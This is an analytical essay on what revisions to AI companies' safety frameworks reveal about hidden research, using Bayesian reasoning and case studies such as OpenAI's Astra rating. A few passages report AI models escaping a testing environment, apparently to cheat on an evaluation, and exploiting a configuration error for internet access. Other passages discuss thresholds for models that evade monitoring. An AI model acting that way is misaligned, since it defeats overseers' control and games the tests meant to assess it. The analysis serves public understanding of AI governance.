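Some of this was a return to earlier ideas. In version 2.1, Anthropic had described a model that could help people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The new version similarly describes a team of recent PhD graduates who lack top expertise.

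A reader in May could still have suspected that Anthropic's models were getting close to meeting the old threshold, because a company has more reason to replace "significantly help" with a stricter phrase when it can no longer confidently rule out that its models do this. The August risk report gave this suspicion some support. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

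Of Anthropic's revisions, this one came closest to revealing a finding before the company announced it. The words Anthropic removed in May described much the same capability that it acknowledged less than three months later, in August. This overlap doesn't prove that the models would have met the old threshold, which also required a more destructive weapon. Nor does it show that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing it, since a threshold that depends on the word "significantly" is hard to apply.

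### What readers could have inferred in July

In July 2026 a careful reader had good reason to think Anthropic was seriously debating whether it had crossed the threshold for automated research. The company had redefined the threshold twice within just over four months of the rewrite, and a risk report was due by late August. It had explained the latest change by describing a case in which AI dramatically sped up progress. METR had publicly criticised the company's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic's own figures showed how much of its code Claude was writing.

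Someone who had read METR's May review and the coding figures could have reached nearly the same view without reading version 3.4. The change log mainly added that the dispute had come to depend on the choice of baseline.

In July, Anthropic decided to let fewer employees see its unredacted risk reports. In November, METR's account of the redactions showed that the company had evidence about its research pace that it thought could help competitors. Anthropic may have had this kind of information in mind when it restricted access, although its stated reason would also cover other secrets.

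The reader could not have known how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two, or that the company thought it plausible that it had already passed two. "Model 2" was also still undisclosed. These facts emerged only in August and November, and the private estimate became public only because METR had access to the unredacted risk report.

The July revision also did not point clearly towards the November determination. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, so their direction alone might have led a reader to expect a later announcement of a crossing, or none. Anthropic announced one four months after the revision. The policy's wording had allowed it to do so on the basis of expected progress since April, and readers looking for new text in July had no particular reason to reread that wording.

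## When the framework stayed the same: OpenAI's Astra

Anthropic's November determination relied on wording it had published seven months earlier. OpenAI's Astra is a clearer example of a company relying on existing wording. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework, which had not changed for almost sixteen months.

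In April 2025, OpenAI set out two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and either is enough. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

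### From a possible rating to a release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, a conclusion its staff had reached the day before. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

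On 18 August OpenAI said that, besides the two-week pause in training, it had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also cited a security incident earlier that summer as a reason for the slowdown. In the same post OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment and to better reflect what future models could do, but it gave no date.

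OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, citing several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

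These results are impressive, but outsiders can't use them to fully check the rating. OpenAI's explanation of the rating matches the first condition, but that condition refers to "many" critical systems and the post gives details for only a few. OpenAI's framework also allows it to use "holistic judgment", so test scores don't automatically determine a rating.

OpenAI concluded in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. When it announced the rating, it declined to say exactly when Astra would be widely available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

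### What a reader of revisions would have missed

Someone watching only for revisions to OpenAI's framework would have seen none before or after 7 August. The only alert that month was a false alarm from ConductAtlas about a different document.

The framework could even have misled a careful reader in July 2026, weeks before OpenAI announced a model that reached Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached that level, so a reader could reasonably have concluded from the lack of an update that no such model was close.

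A reader would have learned more by following OpenAI's ratings of its models. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg, that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. Two months later, OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity. That left Critical as the only cybersecurity threshold still to cross, so a reader could have known which threshold to watch, though not when Astra would arrive.

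OpenAI has now applied several thresholds from the same version of its framework. The last row of the table comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| Threshold in the April 2025 text | Model OpenAI placed at that level | Date | Time since the revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 3 months |
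| High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 10 months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Astra | September 2026 | 16 months |
| High, AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 19 months |

The intervals range from three months to more than a year and a half, so the revision date was a poor guide to when any of these announcements would come.

### Why a rating can reveal more than new wording

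When a company announces that a model has reached an existing threshold, outsiders learn which model it was and roughly when it happened, rather than having to guess from a new threshold whether a model is near it. The company also defined the threshold before it had the result, so it had less opportunity to fit the definition to the model. Anthropic's 2026 redefinitions are harder to interpret because the company changed the test shortly before applying it.

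The Astra rating also led OpenAI to delay a flagship product and hold back its largest planned training run, which it would have been unlikely to do for a capability it considered remote. By contrast, a new sentence in a framework may have almost no effect on a company's plans until a model reaches the level it describes.

The self-improvement rating is even closer to what outsiders usually hope to learn from revisions. OpenAI bases that rating on how much a model helps its researchers, so unless the company applied it as a precaution, the rating indicates how much the model could speed up OpenAI's research. The April 2025 revision that made self-improvement a separate category revealed nothing comparable about any model.

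Ratings have weaknesses as evidence too. OpenAI grades its own models, and it can benefit from announcing that one of them is dangerously capable. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the perfect ExploitBench score among the model's selling points, although the company had raised the contamination problem two days earlier. The new benchmark and the experts' tests are better evidence. OpenAI said it was reporting the two unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, so at least some people outside the company could check them.

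A rating can also come late. OpenAI announced its first concern about Astra within a day, but the public learned nothing in the preceding months about the model's progress towards the threshold. A well-timed revision to the framework could in principle have given an earlier warning.

### Has OpenAI published a new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. When it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still linked the framework's name to the April 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It added, "We're working on a framework to codify these practices." This framework might be the promised rewrite or a separate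 document, but it was unfinished on 28 September.

The nine items listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November included an update to the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 17 November OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed models in the three tracked categories from April 2025, using the same High and Critical levels.

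The next day OpenAI published its post on managing risk from training to deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It also disclosed pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. EconoTimes mentioned no new framework.

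OpenAI announced an eleven-day pause and a delayed model in a blog post, seven weeks after the pause had ended. People hope to find this sort of news by reading frameworks closely.

### The disputed change to the Preparedness team

Outsiders can also look for clues in how a company organises its staff. On 17 August, the day before OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI had divided this work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a share sale.

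"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin thought OpenAI had lost something important because no single team now had the whole picture. But a company might also divide the work this way because each risk now needs its own specialists, or because it wants those specialists to work more closely with the people building the models.

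The change reveals little about Astra under any of these readings. OpenAI said the evaluations that raised its concern took place in the few days before 7 August, so those results are unlikely to have caused a reorganisation in late July. The leaders' three subjects also match the tracked categories in the existing framework, so the reorganisation didn't point to a new area of concern. If it meant that OpenAI considered severe risks less pressing, the delays to Astra that the company announced a few days later would be hard to explain.

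### What an unrevised framework can mean

The simplest explanation for why OpenAI didn't revise its framework before August is that it already had a threshold that fitted Astra. A framework should work this way, so the lack of a revision is weak evidence that nothing has happened. OpenAI could announce the rating, delay the model and then approve its release without changing a definition.

This explains the rating better than it explains the response. The 2025 text gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI described its stricter controls for Astra in blog posts, beginning with the one on 7 August. These posts provided some of the information that a revised framework would otherwise have included.

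OpenAI was also slow to update the framework, at least by its own expectations. Three months after confirming that it had a Critical model, it still had not done so. Since April 2025, Anthropic has published six new versions of its policy and Google DeepMind has published two. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023. That exaggerates the framework's age, because OpenAI changed its risk categories and its rules for judging safeguards in 2025, but the company agreed that the text no longer covered everything it needed to.

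The delay may have a good reason. In September OpenAI called its guidelines for training "initial" and expected them to change as it learned more, and a company might sensibly wait for its practices to settle before writing them into a formal policy. OpenAI did update other public documents. It issued its separate legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May and the new Model Spec in October. The *Frontier Governance Framework* said that OpenAI would continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but that was too general to suggest that a rewrite was close.

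No public evidence suggests that OpenAI had a revision ready and held it back, either to avoid revealing its research or to keep its options open before a share sale. Outsiders couldn't easily detect this, though, because its framework sets no deadline for publishing changes. OpenAI announced Astra's abilities in August, the day after its staff reached a conclusion, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to hide them. The announcement is weaker evidence about the months before August, when OpenAI may have had forecasts that it didn't share.

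The public record best fits a mixture of the first two explanations. OpenAI had a usable threshold but had not finished writing the rules for what should happen after a model crossed it.

When the new version appears, it will be several months after the disclosures that prompted it, and much of its content may already be familiar from the posts of August, September and November. Any parts that OpenAI has not already explained, such as a new tracked category or a change to the Critical threshold for self-improvement, will be the ones worth examining for signs of unannounced research.

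## Other reasons a framework changes

A company may revise its safety framework because of a law, a competitor, a complaint or a missed deadline, and more than one of these causes can apply to the same revision. Before inferring hidden research from a new sentence, a reader has to check whether any of them explains it just as well.

| Cause | Case | Sign to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | A statute or official code used the same words earlier |
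| Imitation | OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories, April 2025 | Another company used the same words earlier |
| A public promise | Meta's first framework, February 2025 | The company publishes just before a summit or deadline |
| Clarification | Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, April 2026 | Readers had questioned the old wording |
| Correction | Anthropic's testing interval, October 2024 | The company admits missing the old requirement |
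| Competition | Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause, February 2026 | The company loosens rules for many risks at once and cites its rivals |
| An incident | OpenAI's promised rewrite, August 2026 | A public failure came shortly before |
| An outside audience | Anthropic's advice to the industry, February 2026 | The company asks others to act, or promises little itself |

### Text written to match the law

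On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance. It covers the same four risks as the EU's code of practice: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Much of the wording matches too. The code's definition of cyber offence, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, ends with four examples: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. OpenAI gives the same examples in the same order. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, and California's law lists the same crimes.

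OpenAI also used California's figures for the scale of harm, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both are far below the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A reader who compared the two documents without knowing the law might think OpenAI had become far more worried about smaller disasters.

The new categories are very weak evidence of what OpenAI is building or has found. The company called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and set no capability levels for it. It also made its legal staff responsible for overseeing updates to the document.

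Readers can learn more from the parts of a framework that the law leaves open. The EU code requires a company to include a level that its model has not yet reached, but the company writes the definition. That OpenAI has a high level for loss of control therefore reveals almost nothing, but how it defines that level may show what it worries about. At the middle of OpenAI's three levels, for example, a model can reliably evade detection even when OpenAI monitors its written reasoning.

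Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework shortly before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covered cyber offence and described a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities. At the time, Anthropic's voluntary policy listed cyber operations only as a subject for further investigation, with no threshold. Someone who mistook the new document for a revision of that policy might have suspected that an unreleased model had become dangerous at hacking.

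California's law is enough to explain why Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February, it again set no threshold for cyberattacks. This suggests that the compliance framework reflected a legal duty rather than a change in Anthropic's own priorities.

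### Shared lists and borrowed wording

By December 2025, eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covered chemical or biological weapons, and six covered automated AI research. Companies may have reached similar lists because they saw similar abilities in their models. They also read one another's frameworks, and at least one acknowledged borrowing.

On 3 February, Meta (2025) listed four criteria for including a risk in its framework: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published five criteria for its tracked categories and credited Meta's framework in a footnote as a partial influence. OpenAI kept three of Meta's labels, changed "catastrophic" to "severe", and added "measurable" as a separate criterion, whereas Meta had asked for a threat scenario that it could simulate.

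The criteria OpenAI borrowed reveal less about its own research than the one it added. Its requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable repeats a phrase Meta had already used, so it may not reflect anything OpenAI's staff had recently seen. The added emphasis on measurement is a better clue to OpenAI's concerns, since the company was also moving towards automated tests.

OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it said didn't fit the new criteria. The borrowing may have contributed to that decision, though OpenAI didn't say so. Meta had used its similar criteria for a shorter list of risks, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats.

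The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published in June, gave similar criteria for singling out some risks, including a credible pathway to extreme harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible. A company that adopted these criteria later could have taken them from Meta, OpenAI or the industry body.

Companies can also start from a template, such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy. METR based it mainly on the EU code and partly on its own comparison of existing frameworks, so an idea can pass from one company's framework to another's through METR. The template always includes the EU's four risks. One of its example thresholds is for a model that lets machine learning researchers work more than twice as fast. A company could keep that threshold without having tested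 a model for it.

Companies probably borrow some material from each other's frameworks without acknowledging it. Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, from September 2025, referred to "situational awareness and stealth" that could defeat monitoring. About six weeks after Google deleted that level, OpenAI published its highest level for loss of control, which used the same two terms. A model reaches OpenAI's level when monitoring the model and its written reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

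Google had described much the same danger eight months before OpenAI did. The similarity could also come from shared discussions or public research, and OpenAI must have thought the danger relevant enough to include. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's document might have concluded that the company had just encountered an unusually stealthy model.

A framework's publication date can mislead as much as its wording. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta released its framework shortly before an AI summit in France and had already promised at the Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its own framework a day after Meta's, so the summit may have influenced its timing too. It would be risky to infer from these two dates that both companies had made a discovery that winter.

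### Clarifications and corrections

Companies make some revisions only to answer readers' questions, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of AI progress. A company may also clarify a rule to defend itself, as OpenAI did in the dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a California law that now requires companies to follow their published frameworks.

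The 2025 text gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy when it described the risks of High cyber capability. But its list of required safeguards called for protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal deployment, without any condition about autonomy, so the critics' reading is more natural.

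If OpenAI adds the condition about autonomy to its promised new framework, the February dispute will be the first explanation to consider. The change would not be good evidence that OpenAI has a new model with strong hacking skills but little autonomy.

Corrections are easiest to recognise when a company admits what went wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy's full requirements during the first year. One was the missing sixfold buffer in its tests, and the others were more mundane:

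- It completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous rule might have required. It then clarified the rule.
- Some tests left out basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic began tracking these gaps systematically.

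Anthropic confirmed that it lengthened the interval because of the missed deadline, and said that the extra time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a reasonable aim, but Anthropic could also have kept the deadline and assigned more staff. A reader who noticed only the new interval might have inferred that Anthropic expected its models to improve more slowly.

Companies may not acknowledge other corrections. Anthropic's May 2025 footnote on insiders may have been one, since the company narrowed the standard a few days before applying it. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic said it would try not to make the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them. That promise covers only the roadmap, so it doesn't rule out weakening a threshold or a security rule for the same reason.

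### Loosening rules because of competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer has a dangerous model without comparable protection, whether or not that model has been released. OpenAI's announcement described the clause more narrowly, as a response to a competitor's release. Fortune reported criticism of the clause the next day.

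OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms that the competitor has such a model, judges that adjusting its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

Readers can check these conditions. If OpenAI loosens a safeguard under this clause, it should be able to point to a competitor's model, and the change may reveal more about that competitor than about OpenAI's research. If OpenAI loosens a rule without mentioning a competitor, the clause doesn't explain the change, and readers have more reason to consider other causes, including an upcoming model that couldn't meet the old rule.

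Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without changing the framework.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, acting on a forecast about its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also promised to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

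Anthropic's explanation fits the scope of the change, which affected its whole policy rather than one threshold that a new model might have been about to cross. But a company that expects strong competition may also have a powerful model it wants to release, and both would be reasons to loosen its rules. Anthropic's explanation therefore makes the revision weaker evidence of such a model but doesn't rule one out.

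### Incidents and outside audiences

About a month after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that two OpenAI models had escaped a secure testing environment, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Unreleased models therefore contributed to the planned revision. But OpenAI had already disclosed the breach, so a new rule on monitoring models during testing would add little evidence of research that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed.

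Three days after promising the rewrite, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors. The request could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously after the breach.

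The suspicion is reasonable but incomplete. The law requires only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, so small startups would not face the new costs unless California extended the rules to them. OpenAI also had a clear safety reason, because the breach had happened during testing, one of the stages the company wanted the state to regulate. Kimura accepted that both motives could be real.

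If California adopts OpenAI's proposals, other companies' frameworks may resemble OpenAI's practices because the law requires it. Readers who find the same wording in a law and a framework need to check which came first, because the company may have helped write the rule it appears to be following.

Some parts of a framework are explicitly addressed to other companies and governments. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic recommended that developers whose models could help create new chemical or biological weapons adopt security roughly equal to SL4, a demanding level defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models at this threshold, Anthropic promised protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, applied to more kinds of use. A reader who took the recommendation to describe Anthropic's own plans would have overestimated the security it was building.

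There is less evidence that companies revise frameworks for investors. Investors learned of Anthropic's November determination from a securities filing, not a framework revision. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares, which gives it a reason to care how its new framework looks, but no public evidence connects those plans to any particular wording.

### Naming a danger to make an impression

A company may also name a danger partly to improve its image. A threshold for superhuman research can suggest that the company expects to build something extraordinary, and a long list of risks can make it look responsible. Companies have an interest in making these impressions. OpenAI used Astra's hacking score as a selling point, but that doesn't show that it wrote any threshold for publicity.

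Readers can partly test this suspicion by looking at what a company gives up. Adding a category takes little effort, especially if the company calls it exploratory and attaches no duties to it. Delaying a model or paying for new safeguards is a much bigger sacrifice. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI said its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that only wanted to appear advanced would have easier ways to do it.

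Companies also have reasons to word their frameworks more vaguely. Competitors may learn from a precise threshold, and California can now fine a company for breaking its own published rules. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to prefer broader wording.

Meta and Anthropic have both said they left out some details for security reasons. Meta said it would not publish every step in its threat scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security. Anthropic described its 2024 security plans only at a high level to avoid weakening its defences. Neither company said it was trying to stop readers from inferring its research plans.

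The claim that companies write more blandly because outsiders study their revisions remains unproven. Anthropic's change logs show no clear trend. The company explained its changes in detail in May 2025, only briefly in May 2026, and at length again that July, when it had good reason to know people were reading closely.

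## How much one revision should change a belief

A company may revise its safety framework because of a law, a competitor or a missed deadline. These other possible causes make a revision weaker evidence of hidden research, but rarely make it worthless. Readers can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a new sentence should change their belief, and even rough numbers can show that the sentence is weaker evidence than it seems.

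### Bayes' rule

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will announce a particular capability within six months. The odds are then 1 to 4, because the announcement has one chance in five of coming and four chances in five of not coming. When the company revises its framework, the reader can update those odds with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this revision if the announcement is coming, divided by its probability if no announcement is coming. A vague revision, such as a promise to pay more attention to cyber risk, might be twice as likely if the announcement is coming. Starting odds of 1 to 4 then become 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. A specific revision, such as detailed safeguards for models that can break into browsers unaided, might be ten times as likely. The same starting odds then become 10 to 4,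 or 71%.

The same calculations are easier to follow as counts, so the table shows 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one. All its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

| What the reader sees | Announcement coming | No announcement coming | Chance of an announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A vague revision | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| A specific revision | 40 | 16 | 71% |
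| A specific revision that a new law would also explain | 40 | 120 | 25% |

In this example, a company with something to announce is less likely to write the specific revision (40 cases in 200) than the vague one (80 in 200). The specific revision is still much better evidence, because companies with nothing to announce hardly ever write it.

The last row adds a rival cause, a new law that leads many companies with nothing to announce to write the sentence too. Companies with something to announce write it as often as before. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.3, so the reader should end up at 25%, barely above the starting point. People who study revisions can easily miss this by asking only whether a company with a dangerous model would write such a sentence, and not how often a company without one would.

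A reader's conclusion depends as much on their starting belief as on the revision. A reader who began at 2% would reach only 17% after the specific revision, while one who began at 50% would reach 91%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a revision is and still disagree about what the company is doing.

The lack of a revision is also evidence, but usually weak, because an announcement can come without one, as OpenAI's Astra announcement did. In the table, 160 of the 200 companies with an announcement coming did not write the specific revision, and neither did 784 of the other 800. A reader who sees no such revision should therefore lower the probability of a coming announcement only from 20% to 17%.

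### Clues that come from the same decision

When a company revises its framework, it often publishes a blog post about the revision on the same day. If the company writes a post about every revision, then once the reader has seen the revision, the post would appear whether or not an announcement was coming. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 71%. A reader who counted the post as a second clue, also worth a factor of ten, would multiply the odds by 100 and mistakenly go from 20% to 96%.

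A post can add evidence if it contains new details. If those details are, given the revision, one and a half times as likely when an announcement is coming as when one isn't, the probability of an announcement rises to 79%. The general rule is to judge each new clue as if the earlier ones were already known.

News coverage makes double counting especially tempting, because articles based on the same document may feel like independent confirmation. Suppose someone starts at 20%, reads a vague revision and four articles about it, and doubles the odds for each of the five. They would end at 89%, when the evidence supports only 33%.

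Independent evidence is rarer. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on the company's internal data, so an error in that data could have misled both organisations in the same way.

### The base-rate trap

People often cite a model release soon after a revision as evidence that revisions predict announcements. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rate, meaning how often models come out anyway.

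*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new Google model on 18 November. It was Google DeepMind's fourth release in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That is an average of 2.45 releases per 30 days. If releases come at random times but at a steady average rate, the chance of none in 30 days is e^(−2.45), or about 9%, so the chance of at least one is about 91%.

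If Google had revised its framework on any day that autumn, a new model would almost certainly have followed within a month, but a randomly chosen date would have predicted a release equally well.

| Pace of releases | Average number in 30 days | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Most that one "hit" can multiply the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four in seven weeks | 2.45 | 91% | 1.1 |
| One every 30 days | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
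| One every four months | 0.25 | 22% | 4.5 |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the theory that revisions signal releases. Even if a release always followed a revision within 30 days, the likelihood ratio at Google's pace would be only 1.1 (100% divided by 91%). Someone who gave the theory a 20% chance should raise that to 21% after seeing a release within 30 days of a revision. At a pace of one release every four months, the same observation would justify raising it to 53%.

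The calculation is approximate. Companies don't release models at random, and if they space them evenly, the chances are somewhat higher. At one release every 12 days, for example, every 30-day period would contain at least two. Seven busy weeks may also overstate how often Google releases models over a whole year, so it's better to use the release rate around the revision in question.

When a company revises its framework often, a research announcement is likely to come soon after a revision even if the two are unrelated. Between Anthropic's versions 3.0 and 3.4, for example, 85% of days fell within 30 days after a revision.

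Readers can partly avoid this problem by predicting something rarer than a release. Gemini 4 Neon scored only one point more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's main index, so its release would have been weak evidence for a theory about a dangerous new capability. The release of the first Claude model to need ASL-3 safeguards was much more distinctive. A reader in May 2025 who thought it equally likely to happen on any day of the following year would have given it about a 2% chance of happening within eight days of the footnote change. The timing is hard to dismiss as a coincidence, although a prediction made at the time would have been far more convincing than one reconstructed afterwards.

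Long change logs make coincidences more likely. OpenAI listed twelve changes in April 2025. If each had a 5% chance of resembling some later announcement by luck, the chance that at least one would is 46%. A reader who searches the whole list after the announcement will often find a match.

### The record so far

The table below lists the main revisions from 2025 and 2026 that a reader might have used to make a prediction. "Yes" means the company's text contained a specific prediction that later came true. "Inferable" means it contained no such prediction, but a careful reader could have guessed what was coming.

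| Revision | Related announcement | Specific prediction that came true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025: thresholds beyond ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3, May 2025 | No, but inferable |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025: severe biological capability "on the cusp" | ChatGPT agent treated as High, July 2025 | Yes, though with no date |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025: separate category for self-improvement | Goals for an automated researcher, October 2025 | No |
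| OpenAI version 2, April 2025: persuasion removed | – | No |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025: footnote on insiders | Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3, May 2025 | No, but inferable |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025: harmful manipulation | Results of tests on people, March 2026 | No, but inferable |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026: junior researcher threshold removed | – | No |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026: firmer response to stealth | – | No |
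| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026: weapons threshold redefined | Possible "significant uplift" acknowledged, August 2026 | No, but inferable |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026: automated research threshold raised | Threshold declared met, November 2026 | No |

Only one of the ten changes contained a specific prediction that came true, and OpenAI had stated that one openly.

Counting the four inferable cases as successes would raise the score from one in ten to five in ten, so the choice of scoring rule matters more than anything else in the table. The generous rule is also more vulnerable to hindsight bias. In May 2025, a reader could have drawn several other guesses from the footnote about insiders, including that Anthropic had found a spy. The connection to Claude Opus 4 is easy to see once that model exists.

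The sample is also very small, and its ten changes are not independent, since three come from a single OpenAI document and two relate to the same Anthropic model. Even if they were independent, one success in ten would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The selection of revisions is also biased. The table covers eight of the twelve revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made to their frameworks. The other four mostly gave readers less evidence. People remember the revisions that seemed revealing, which makes inferring research from revisions look more successful than it is.

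A reader also can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the table. That would require knowing how often companies make similar changes when no announcement follows, and how often they announce something without making a change first. OpenAI's ratings since April 2025 suggest that announcements without a new revision beforehand are not rare.

### A test on company filings

Finance researchers have tested a similar method on a far larger sample. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) examines the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. It tests whether companies that changed their wording from the previous year went on to do worse than companies that kept it.

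They used four methods to measure how similar each report was to the one from the same period a year earlier. One method, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words, for a score of 0.83. If the second sentence is "We expect weakness in sales", the score drops to 0.25. Another method counts the edits that a comparison program finds, as a reader of safety frameworks would.

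Each month the researchers sorted companies into fifths by how much their filings had changed. After adjusting for standard measures of risk, an investor who bought shares in the companies whose filings had changed least and bet against those whose filings had changed most would have gained 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, or up to 7% a year. Changes in the section on risk factors, the closest thing in these filings to a safety framework, were more informative. Sorting by that section alone would have raised the gain to 1.88 percentage points a month, or over 22% a year.

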